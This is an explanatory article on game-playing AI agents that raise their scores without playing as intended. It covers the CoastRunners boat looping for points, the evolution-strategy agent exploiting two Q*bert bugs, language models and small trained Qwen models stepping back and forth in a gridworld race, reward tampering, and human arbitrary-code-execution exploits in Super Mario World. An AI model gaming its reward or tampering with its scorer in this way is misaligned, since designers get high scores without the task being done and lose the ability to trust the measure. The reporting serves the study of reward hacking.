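# Game-playing AI agents that exploit bugs or alter the game's state instead of playing

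## What does a game-playing agent see, do and get rewarded for?

A game-playing agent is a program that observes the state of a game and chooses actions. Researchers train and test agents on video games partly because a video game usually has a score, which they can use to measure success. Some agents have raised their score without playing as the game's designers intended. They have circled to collect points without ever finishing, triggered bugs that gave them points, or changed the files and memory of the program that runs the game. Which of these an agent can do depends on the software that connects it to the game, and on how that software calculates the reward, the number the agent is trained to maximise.

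### One step of an Atari game

The process is easiest to follow in games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. Agents play them on an emulator, a program that imitates a console so that the original game can run on another computer. Most of this research uses an emulator called Stella. Marc Bellemare and three colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) on top of it so that one agent could play dozens of games through the same interface. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes cartridges that typically hold two to four kilobytes of game code and a console with 128 bytes of memory for whatever changes during play. Those 128 bytes hold the game state, meaning every value that defines the current situation, such as positions, lives, level and score.

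At each step the agent receives an observation, normally the screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It then chooses an action. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* for the current version of ALE list 18 actions: the nine joystick positions (including centre), each with or without the fire button. ALE passes the action to the emulator, Stella, which advances the game. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Stella then sends the new screen and the contents of memory to a layer of code between the emulator and the agent. That layer works out the score, converts it into a reward, and sends the agent the reward and the new screen. The cycle can repeat up to 60 times a second.

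The agent often gets a poorer view than a human player would. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter shrank the screen to a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, stacked four of these images to show movement, and let the agent choose a new action only every fourth frame. Researchers can also give the agent the game's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, an option the Farama Foundation documents for each game. The agent then has its designers' permission to read the memory, but it can change the memory only by moving the joystick.

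### How the score becomes a reward

An Atari game keeps a score and draws it on the screen, but the reward comes from the scorer, the code that reads the outcome of a game and turns it into the reward or the test result. Developers have to fit the scorer to each game separately. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) points out that they must extract each game's score from its memory and identify the conditions that end a game.

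The Farama Foundation's *Game Integration*, a guide to software that turns games for several old consoles into training environments, shows how developers can base a reward on a game's score. One file gives the score's address in memory and its format, such as four bytes read as a single whole number. Another file defines the reward. By default, the reward is the change in the score from its previous value, multiplied by a coefficient that the developer sets.

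Suppose the score is 1,200. In the four-byte format, it is stored in memory as 0, 0, 4 and 176, since 4 × 256 + 176 = 1,200. The agent shoots an enemy worth 25 points, and the game changes the last byte from 176 to 201. The scorer reads 1,225, subtracts 1,200 and, with a coefficient of 1, gives a reward of 25.

The scorer only subtracts one number from another, so anything that changes the stored score in the same way produces the same reward, whatever happened to the enemy. If an error in the game's code adds 25 points for no reason, the reward is 25. The reward is also 25 if another program on the same computer replaces the 176 with 201 while the game is paused.

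The guide advises developers to test whether they have found the right address by overwriting the value in memory and playing on. If they set the score to 9,999, for example, it should become 10,000 after one more point. If the new number has no effect on the game, they have probably found a copy, such as the high score.

The scorer can also be wrong when the game works correctly. The guide warns that developers may tell the scorer to read too many bytes. The score is then correct until a later level, when the game uses the neighbouring memory for something else, "suddenly giving you a very large score". In the example above, if the second of the four bytes belonged to a count of keys, picking up one key would change that byte from 0 to 1 and give the agent a reward of 65,536.

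### Policy, episode and return

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, and it assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. Training an agent means changing its policy. An episode is one run of the game, from a fresh start to a natural end such as the loss of the last life. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

The *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) includes a short sample program that picks random actions until the game is over, adds up the rewards, and prints the total as the episode's score. Each reward is a change in the score, so the total is the final score minus the starting score, regardless of how the score rose.

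Most training methods use a slightly different sum. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, once for every step that the agent has to wait for it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For rewards of 25, 0 and 50, the undiscounted sum is 75. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 25 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9² × 50) = 65.5, so earlier points count for more.

Many agents also receive only the sign of each change in score, not its size. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of how researchers use ALE, describes this as a common practice that puts games with very different point values on one scale. The 25 in the example becomes 1, and so would 65,536. A single huge jump in score then gives no more reward than a small one, while a loop of small gains gives more reward each time the agent repeats it.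 The review mentions such loops as a known weakness of using score to measure performance, because in some games an agent can do best by "getting stuck" in one and ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game.

### Training on reward, and playing through a harness

Agents now come to play in two rather different ways, and the word "reward" does not do the same work in both.

An agent trained on reward starts with a more or less random policy and improves it by playing. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used one of the simplest methods, an evolution strategy. Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each round they made 798 randomly altered copies, let the copies play, ranked them by game score alone, and took a weighted average of the best 50 as the next network. Nobody explained the game to the network. In Q\*bert, a game of hopping on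 cubes, this process found two bugs that earned many points.

Other methods, called reinforcement learning, adjust a single network after each batch of play so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) trains agents this way on the early tasks of *Pokémon Red*, with a Game Boy emulator inside the training environment. The game itself offers few rewards, so *PokeRL* uses its own, more frequent rewards. It also adds mechanisms to keep agents from falling into loops or pressing menu buttons endlessly.

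A language model has already been trained when it starts to play. It receives instructions in words and acts through a harness, software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game and may offer other tools. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple harness for 20 Atari games. The harness sends the model a description of the game and its controls, a short history of recent play and the current frame. The model returns a brief thought and one to ten actions. The harness checks these against the list of permitted actions before carrying them out, and treats an invalid answer as doing nothing. The reward reaches the model as a line of text reporting a positive or negative score, and it does not change the network. The older approach of training agents on reward still works better for this kind of play. Such agents ranked first in 14 of the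 16 games for which Fu and colleagues could find them.

Harnesses differ a good deal in what they pass between the game and the model. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) quotes Google's account of how its Gemini model played *Pokémon Blue*. The model received a screenshot and selected values from the game's memory, and the harness turned its answers into button presses. The model could also call on two other copies of itself, one prompted to find paths and the other to solve boulder puzzles. In *VISTA* (2026), the harness is purely mechanical software that carries out the model's requests, such as looking again at an earlier frame, and returns the results.

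*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends *VISTA* so that the model can write a short Python program that keeps playing while the model waits. With the same model and the same budgets, the success rate on 120 browser games played in real time rose from 38.3 to 68.6 per cent, which shows why developers provide such tools. The program runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, without network access, and it receives only screenshots. The scorer computes success from the game state, which neither the model nor its program receives. A harness that gave the model an unrestricted command line on the computer running the game would put the game's files within the model's reach.

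### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title as a wider term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally stated but misses the intended outcome. One of their examples is a boat that circles to hit the same blocks instead of finishing its race. They add that a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high rewards may count an exploited loophole as a success, but it is a problem for someone who wants the task done.

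In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed what they call the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. In the cases that matter here, R₁ is the proxy, the reward that the agent actually gets, and R₂ is the true reward, which measures what the designer wanted. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the returns that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, for which

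J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, changing from π to π′ increases the agent's reward but makes the outcome worse by the designer's standard. The Farama Foundation's guide describes games in which an enemy reappears whenever the player defeats it, so a player can stand still and collect points forever. As an example with invented numbers, suppose π finishes the game with 1,000 points, while π′ stays with the enemy and collects 5,000. If the proxy reward is points and the true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, π′ earns more proxy reward but less true reward than π, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

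Skalse and colleagues show how hard it is to avoid this, using the example of a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value. If its reward counts only the attic, the robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen is left out. But this holds only if the robot's policy is either to clean a room or not to clean it. If policies can also choose at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are trivial: either the two rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them rates every policy the same.

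This strict definition counts nearly every pair of rewards as hackable. It also concerns what could happen under a pair, whether or not any agent ever finds the offending policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair is hackable does not tell anyone how badly the resulting policy will perform. A later definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is narrower. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and the policy that maximizes the proxy must earn less true reward than that reference policy.

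In games, R₁ is code that anyone can inspect, but R₂ is usually not written down, so an observer has to reconstruct it from what the designers said or from what players think the game is about.

Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that computes or records the reward, for example by altering the memory that stores it, so that the reward no longer reflects what happened.

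### Actions inside and outside the game

A game-internal action uses the game's own controls and has an effect the rules provide for. For example, an agent playing *Breakout* moves the joystick right to move the paddle right. A game-external action reads or changes the program, memory, files or scorer by a route the rules don't provide for, such as writing a new score directly into the computer's memory.

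## What did the boat-racing agent and the Q*bert agent do?

Discussions of reward hacking often mention two early cases together. A boat-racing agent circled for points instead of finishing its race, and an agent playing Q\*bert earned close to a million points without reaching the second level. The boat game's scoring system worked normally, while the Q\*bert agent exploited two programming errors. Both agents affected the game's memory only through its ordinary controls, which were a joystick in Q\*bert and steering controls in the boat race.

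### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets laid out along the route, not for moving along the course, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed a high score would reflect success in the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

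During training, the boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored 20 per cent higher, on average, than human players.

OpenAI adds that the agent's score was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally. Better racing would therefore not have solved the problem, since an agent that had learned to race perfectly would still have increased its reward by going back to the lagoon. The two rewards fit Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair, because circling earns more of the proxy reward (points) and less of the true reward (finishing the race) than racing does.

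The boat-racing agent didn't need to exploit a bug. The targets were meant to be hit and reappeared for every player, and a human could have steered the same circle. OpenAI's error was using the score to measure racing. It is harder to judge how often training leads to this result, because Clark and Amodei don't give raw scores or report how many agents they trained.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who ran the Q\*bert experiment, saw milder cases of the same behaviour in two other Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, their best agent hit the mother ship, which occasionally appears at the top of the screen, with 100 per cent accuracy. In *Alien*, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear to collect points for each new arrival, but it could not tell when the invincibility ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attributed this behaviour to their decision to use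 the full size of each reward instead of only its sign, which drew the agents towards the largest rewards, "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective".

### How the evolution strategy worked

The Q\*bert result came from a study by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, which tested whether a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more specialised one that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. They compared the two methods on eight Atari games, with three training runs per game for each method. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. In each round, one processor tested the current policy, and the other 399 each tested two altered copies, or offspring, for a total of 798.

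An episode could last at most 25,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of play at four frames per step and 60 frames per second. Losing a life did not end the episode, because the researchers wanted agents to be able to learn strategies that span several lives. Each episode began with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the agent did nothing, so that it did not always face the same situation.

Each round follows the method outlined earlier: the offspring play, and a weighted average of the best 50, called the parents, becomes the next network. In symbols, let θ be the list of numbers that make up the current network. Offspring i is θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random draws from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the changes. Once each offspring has played one episode, the program computes the next network as

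θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀),

where ε₁ is the noise of the offspring with the highest score, ε₂ that of the runner-up, and so on. The weights depend only on rank:

wᵢ = (ln 50.5 − ln i) / S, where S is the sum of (ln 50.5 − ln j) for j from 1 to 50.

S is 47.6. Because ln 1 is 0, the best offspring's weight is ln 50.5 divided by 47.6, or 3.92 / 47.6, which is about 8.2 per cent. The second gets 6.8 per cent, the tenth 3.4 per cent and the fiftieth 0.02 per cent.

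The formula does not include the score itself, so the best offspring gets a weight of 8.2 per cent whether it scores 10,000 points or hits a bug and scores a million. If the weights were proportional to the scores, and the other 49 parents had 10,000 points each, the offspring with a million would have a weight of 67 per cent and would largely determine the next network.

One lucky episode cannot dominate the search, but a bug can still spread if the behaviour that triggers it is repeatable. After the network has moved a little towards the successful noise, more offspring in the next round may trigger the bug, and all of them will rank near the top. The ten best offspring share 51 per cent of the weight, so if all ten found the same bug, they would determine about half of the next change to the network. This is an inference from the formula, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not analyse how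 the bugs spread during training.

The procedure never examines how an offspring got its points. It also uses no general knowledge of games, and it did badly in several of them. In *Seaquest*, its agents dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right without reacting to their falling oxygen supply, and died when it ran out.

### Falling together with the enemy

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the player has to change all of them without being caught by enemies. One enemy, a purple spring-like creature called Coily, follows the player.

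In the first exploit, the agent stopped trying to complete the level. It repeatedly waited until Coily was next to it and then jumped off the pyramid. Coily jumped after it, and the agent got the points for killing an enemy.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained the Q*bert agent's behavior in two different ways. In their February 2018 preprint, they wrote that the agent loses a life with each jump but earns enough points to gain an extra one. By that account, the agent is playing within the rules rather than exploiting a bug. The version in the proceedings of IJCAI-18, an artificial intelligence conference, instead describes a known bug in which the game, for some reason, does not count the fall as a lost life, so the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

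The later explanation has independent support. A player called FujiSkunk described the same trick from experience in a thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened on AtariAge, a forum for people who play old Atari consoles. If Coily jumps onto the top cube just as the player jumps off it, Coily follows, and the player's death does not count. FujiSkunk said this works every time. The post dates from 2 March 2018, only days after the preprint and before the researchers published their explanation.

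### The blinking pyramid

The second exploit produced the enormous scores. The agent completed the first level and then kept hopping from cube to cube, seemingly at random. Instead of the game moving on to the second level, all the cubes began to blink and the score rose quickly, reaching nearly a million by the end of the episode's time limit.

The agent could not do this reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the trained network in 30 episodes that differed only in their starting conditions, and it scored low in 22 of them. This figure appears in the preprint, and TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* repeated it, but the conference version leaves it out.

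A table in the conference version still fits the missing sentence well. For the best of the three training runs, it lists an average score of 263,242 points over the 30 test episodes, with a spread of 433,050. If eight episodes scored about 960,000 points and 22 scored about 10,000, the average would be 263,333 and the standard deviation about 427,000. The omission of the sentence therefore does not look like a correction.

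The other two training runs in the same table averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, so at most one of the three runs learned to use the blinking pyramid to any great effect. After the equivalent of one hour of training on 800 processors, the best run averaged only 8,000 points. The large scores came after that, before training ended at the equivalent of five hours.

OpenAI's method never averaged more than 12,775 points on Q\*bert. The difference between the two methods comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show that the older method is better at finding bugs. Across all eight games, the older method did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 7.

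### Did the bug exist outside the emulator?

The agent had played on an emulator, which could have had errors of its own. Members of the AtariAge forum raised this possibility on the day the thread opened. One had tried to move after completing a level, could not, and wondered whether the emulator was at fault. Another pointed out that the researchers' software used an old version of the Stella emulator.

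On 28 March, a user called gsampson35 reported success, and on 2 April he pointed the other members to a video of himself doing the trick on his own console. He told them to follow the agent's route, pause for a split second when the level ends, and then move, which is possible only on the bottom two rows. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also mention in the conference version that the bug has been reproduced on the original console. The bug was therefore in the game people played in the 1980s, not in Stella.

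The researchers later called the shared fall a known bug, so the belief reported in BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, that no human player had ever uncovered either trick, is wrong about that one. It is uncertain whether the agent was the first to find the blinking pyramid, because players' memories differ. One AtariAge member had played the game a great deal and never seen it, while FujiSkunk remembered running into it often, though never on purpose.

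FujiSkunk used to move the joystick while the game was still adding up the bonus for a completed level, to get a quick start on the next one. Sometimes this sent the player off the bottom of the pyramid, and the next level then started in very different colours. FujiSkunk always died too soon to make use of the bug and never noticed any extra points. This memory is weak evidence because FujiSkunk shared it after the news broke, but moving the joystick during the bonus is close to what gsampson35 described a month later, when he had the trick working. Players may well have triggered the bug without learning how to exploit it.

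The BBC also asked Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version of Q\*bert. He said it "certainly doesn't look right", but he did not expect the arcade version to behave the same way. He was not familiar with the code of the Atari port, a version rewritten for different hardware. His comment supports the view that this was an error and not a hidden bonus, but does not explain it.

Nobody seems to have found the cause in the code. The researchers called the reason unknown in both versions of their paper. One forum member guessed that completing the level on the last life might corrupt a value in memory, but FujiSkunk doubted that the number of lives mattered. In August 2018, the last person to post in the thread was still asking whether someone could track down the cause. The Atari Compendium, a catalogue that includes bugs in Atari games, lists a "Glitched pyramid" and credits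 the three researchers, but its entry describes only the effect.

The agent's only outputs were joystick movements, so if the bug does corrupt memory, the game's own code wrote the faulty values. Both Q\*bert tricks are therefore bug exploits rather than state editing, and a person with a joystick can perform either of them.

### The boat race as a small grid

*CoastRunners* is too complicated for anyone to work out exactly what each policy would earn. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a board of five by five squares. A track of eight squares runs around a central wall, and four of them have arrows that point clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. The program also keeps a performance score, which the agent never receives, that adds clockwise movement and subtracts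 counter-clockwise movement.

A full lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, so it earns (4 × 3) − 8 = 4 points. The agent can also earn 4 points in eight moves by stepping onto one arrow and back four times. Over an episode of 100 moves, an agent that does laps goes around the track more than twelve times and earns 50 points, the same as an agent that steps back and forth.

Circling earned more reward than racing in *CoastRunners*, but on the grid, stepping back and forth earns the same as racing, so the reward gives an agent no reason to prefer laps. An agent that wastes a few moves while racing earns less than one that steps back and forth without a mistake.

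Leike and colleagues point out that the reward is not "potential shaped". With a potential-shaped reward, every position has a value and the agent earns the new position's value minus the old one's, so a step forward and a step back cancel out. On this grid, the agent keeps the 3 points when it steps back and can earn them again.

Researchers trained boat-racing agents with two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. With both algorithms, the agents learned to collect a high reward by moving back and forth instead of completing the race. The researchers repeated the training from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the results describe agents that had learned to get reward well.

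Even a network with only 15,749 adjustable numbers finds the boat-race loophole. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used networks of that size and needed agents that behaved properly. It trained them on the true score because an agent trained on the arrow reward alone "discovers the exploit by itself".

### Language models on the same track

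In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the boat race with the board drawn in text characters, and shortened the episodes to 50 moves. In 50 moves, a perfect agent can earn 25 points of reward either by completing laps or by stepping back and forth, but its performance score is 50 if it completes laps and 0 if it steps back and forth.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without training them on the task. The prompt showed each model the board, the symbol for its own position, the four possible moves and its recent history. It did not mention laps or rewards. The table gives the average results, along with those of two smaller models that they trained on the reward.

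| Agent | Reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect back-and-forth (calculated) | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, after training | about 22 | near 0 |

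Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly without being told to. Çağatan and Zhao list the maximum reward as about 50, but they took that estimate from the original game, which has twice as many moves.

The paper presents GPT-5-mini as an example of reward hacking. In one episode, it moved back and forth between two squares from about move 36 onwards, even though it noted in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Its averages make this a doubtful example. Its average performance score of 12.66 amounts to about one and a half laps, so it cannot have spent all its episodes in the loop, and its average reward was well below what the loop could have earned. The prompt did not tell the model about the reward, so it may have gone back and forth because it did not know what else to do. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct did badly on both measures, which suggests poor play more than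 exploitation.

Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its performance from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what the Thinking model achieved without the instruction. By contrast, the boat-race prompt in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) lists the 3-point reward and the penalty for each move, with an instruction to maximise reward over 20 steps. Only the name of the game suggests a race, so a model that stepped back and forth would be following the prompt.

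The training experiment is better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao took four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained them with a method that plays several episodes from the same start and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. Before training, all four had negative average reward and performance scores. Afterwards, models of every size stepped back and forth on a single arrow. The two largest reached a reward of about 22, close to the maximum of 25, but a performance score near 0. This gap between reward and performance was not there before training, so training on the reward must have produced it. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the run with the largest model before it had fully settled, because of its cost.

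Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration: the models find the loop immediately and never try a full lap, which they call the "globally optimal" policy. Full laps are optimal by the performance score, but the models were trained on the reward, which is the same for both policies. A model that tried laps would therefore have gained nothing by switching to them. More exploration might have led some models to settle on laps first, but it would not have given the others a reason to leave the loop. In line with this, a small bonus for more random choices did not stop the models from settling on the loop, and a bonus ten times larger made their output incoherent.

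## Can button presses alone rewrite a platform game's memory?

Using only controllers, players of *Super Mario World*, a platform game for the Super Nintendo, have made the console skip to the closing credits and even run other games. They do this through arbitrary code execution, which means making a running program carry out instructions supplied as data. They understand some of the game's bugs byte by byte, while nobody understands the blinking pyramid in Q\*bert in that much detail.

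Ordinary play changes memory too. When Mario walks right, the number that stores his position goes up. In arbitrary code execution, the player sets such numbers so that they form a program, then triggers a bug that makes the processor run it.

### Positions that double as instructions

A console's memory consists of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Some bytes describe the game, such as where an enemy is standing, and others are instructions for the processor, but nothing in a byte shows which it is. For instance, 76 can be an object's horizontal position on the screen, but the Super Nintendo's processor jumps to another address if it runs the same byte as an instruction.

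Normally the processor runs only the game's own code. The game gives each kind of moving object, or sprite, a number, which it uses to look up the routine that controls the sprite. If a bug produces a number the game never uses, the lookup gives a meaningless address and the processor jumps there anyway. Amaraticando, an editor at the speedrun website TASVideos, describes the same weakness in another of the game's lookups, where a value higher than intended always leads to garbage code because the game cannot handle such errors.

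*Submission #3957* (Masterjun, 2013) explains how a faulty lookup took a tool-assisted run to the credits in 1 minute 39.74 seconds. *Pokémon Plays Twitch* (Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter) describes how players make such runs on an emulator that can advance a game frame by frame and save and restore the whole console's state. The result is a list of the buttons to press on every frame. Masterjun's file lists 45,875 rerecords, which are returns to an earlier point to try something else.

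The exploit starts with a trick in which Yoshi, the dinosaur Mario rides, uses his tongue to stun a flying question-mark block and create sprite number 250. The game has no such sprite, so looking it up sends the processor to address 802 (Masterjun gives these numbers in hexadecimal), which is in the table the console uses to draw sprites. Each entry in the table has four bytes, which hold the horizontal position, the vertical position, the picture number, and properties such as the colours.

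Masterjun could set the positions by moving objects, but had little control over the other two bytes. Masterjun wanted the processor to jump to address 16,921, where the console stores the current state of the controllers. That instruction takes three bytes: 76 for the jump, then 25 and 66 for the address, since 66 × 256 + 25 = 16,921. A switch that Mario can carry happens to have picture number 66, so placing it at horizontal position 76 and vertical position 25 put the three bytes in memory in the right order.

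The switch also had to be in the right place in the table. A new object takes the highest free place, so Masterjun created five Yoshis to fill the higher ones. He later had to remove four of them, because otherwise the egg with a mushroom that Mario needed would have appeared beside a Yoshi far behind him.

### A program made of button presses

The console stores two bytes for each controller. One byte is the sum of the values of the buttons being held, with B, Y, Select, Start, Up, Down, Left and Right worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Holding Start and Up therefore puts the number 24 in memory. The other byte covers the remaining four buttons and has four spare bits, which an ordinary controller leaves at zero. Masterjun's runs set some of these spare bits, so playing them back on a console requires a device that imitates a set of controllers.

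The program that leads to the credits is 11 bytes long. It loads the number 24, writes it to address 256, loads 8, writes that to address 5,062, and returns. Address 256 holds the game mode, a number that determines whether the game shows a level, the credits or something else.

Four controllers supply only eight bytes at a time, so the program has to arrive in parts. It includes an instruction to wait for the next frame, when new button presses replace the old ones, and another to return to the first byte. Masterjun says the success was partly luck, because the console was still updating the controller data while the processor was running it.

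Cecil and colleagues call Masterjun's run the first on TASVideos to reach a game's credits through arbitrary code execution. Masterjun mentions an earlier run by the player antaasas, which used the same glitch and also jumped to the controller data. That run relied on an emulator error, while Masterjun's works on a real console.

A year later, *Submission #4315* (Masterjun, 2014) cut the time to 41.98 seconds with a different bug. If Mario and Yoshi take the same coin at the same moment, the game registers something on Yoshi's tongue although nothing is there. An enemy called Chargin' Chuck then appears in the empty place, and Yoshi can swallow it. The game's data wrongly marks this enemy as a power-up, an item that gives Mario new abilities. This error is normally harmless because Yoshi's tongue passes through a Chuck.

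Once Yoshi has swallowed the Chuck, the game looks up the effect of this power-up and gets an address where the console has no memory at all. The processor then carries out whatever number it last received. Masterjun pressed certain buttons just beforehand to steer the next few accidental instructions, and they lead to the controller data. The program then arrives in the last five frames of input:

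| Frame | Main bytes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 251 | Returns the processor to its normal mode |
| 2 | 169, 24 | Loads the number 24 |
| 3 | 135, 61 | Writes 24 to the address of the game mode |
| 4 | 169, 8 | Loads the number 8 |
| 5 | 141, 198, 19, 32, 114, 128 | Writes 8 to address 5,062 and jumps to the game's main routine |

Most of the remaining bytes make the processor wait for a new frame and start again. The 24 in the second row comes from holding Start and Up on the first controller.

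### Doing it by hand

In January 2015 a player called SethBling reached the credits by hand on an original console in 5 minutes 59.6 seconds. According to Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015), another player, Jeffw356, had found the method on an emulator. The method uses the same coin and Chuck trick, but the processor ends up in the table of the sprites' horizontal positions, which SethBling had filled by moving objects to exact places. A reader commented under the article that he had written an emulator script that showed where each object had to go, and then memorised the places.

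Kotaku reports a later time of 4 minutes 49.8 seconds. Kotaku Australia reports that he eventually finished in under a minute with a new variation of the trick and four controllers plugged in.

A set of instructions called *All Five Games (SMAS+SMW) ACE* shows how short such a program can be. It is for a cartridge that combines *Super Mario World* with four older Mario games, and people can follow it by hand if they have some way of holding down buttons on the extra controllers. For the jump to the credits, the player has Yoshi spit out four shells so that the last bytes of their horizontal positions are 152, 146, 61 and 96. As instructions, these numbers mean:

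- 152: copy the number that the held buttons have loaded, which is 32
- 146, 61: write it to the address of the game mode
- 96: return

Game mode 32 is part of the credits. To make the processor run the shells' positions as code, the player first raises Mario's power-up number to 21, far above the values the game uses. When Mario next collects a mushroom, the game fails to look up its effect, and the processor runs the controller inputs as code, followed by the shells' positions.

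The same method also changes a saved game. The player holds a set of buttons on one controller and lets Mario touch a mushroom, which writes one byte to the battery-powered memory that keeps the cartridge's save files when the console is off. Repeating this with other buttons writes a program into a save file for *Super Mario Bros. 3*, and that program can later start the other games at a chosen level.

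### Loading another game

A program that can write a few bytes can also load a longer program. In January 2014, a team demonstrated this on a real console with an unmodified cartridge at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity marathon. According to Hackaday's *Teaching Mario to Play Pong and Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* (2014), the setup in effect connected eight controllers to get the new program into the console quickly. Masterjun's *Submission #4156* (2014) reports that the eight controllers supplied 16 bytes at a time, two from each, and that the console read them three times per frame, for 48 bytes per frame. At 60 frames a second, that is about 2,900 bytes a second, faster than any person could enter them.

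SethBling later wrote the code for *Flappy Bird*, a simple mobile game, into *Super Mario World*'s memory by hand. He used the coin counter to display coordinates in a level, and each coordinate stood for a byte of code, according to Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game*. CGMagazine's *YouTuber Manually Creates Flappy Bird in Super Mario World* reported that entering the program took about an hour and a half.

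### Murphy's automatic player

In all these cases, people who understood the game's code planned the exploit. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) shows how far an automatic player can get without such knowledge. It describes a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, the predecessor of the Super Nintendo. The paper is full of jokes and appeared on 1 April, but Murphy says the work is real, and he published the source code.

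The older console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory and a controller with eight buttons. Murphy's program reads only the memory, not the screen. It is based on the idea that winning usually makes some numbers in memory go up, such as the score, the level or the player's position.

To find those numbers, Murphy briefly recorded himself playing a game. The program then searched the recording for lists of memory locations whose values, taken together, never went down. It compared such lists the way a dictionary orders words, by the first entry that differs. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, World 2-1 follows World 1-4. The level number falls from 4 to 1, but the world number in front of it rises from 1 to 2, so the pair as a whole goes up. The program collected many such lists from different parts of the recording and gave more weight to those that rose most from beginning to end.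 Together, these lists served as its objective, so it didn't need to be told which byte held the score.

Murphy first had the program try all 256 button combinations on every frame and keep the one that raised the objective most. Mario twitched in place at best, because a single frame of input rarely makes a difference by the next frame. Murphy then cut his own recorded play into ten-frame pieces and used these as building blocks.

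The final version keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of 50 to 800 frames. It saves the emulator's state, plays the first ten frames of one future, and tests how all 40 futures would turn out from there. It then restores the saved state and does the same with the next future. After about 1,600 tests, it commits to the most promising ten frames, replaces the worst futures and repeats the process. Occasionally, it goes back several hundred frames and looks for a better way to play them. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

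This search exploited a bug in the first game Murphy tried. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario kills most enemies by landing on them. The game counts any contact as a landing if Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. In one scene, Mario jumps off one enemy and touches the feet of another just as he begins to fall. This gives him a second bounce, onto a platform he could not otherwise have reached.

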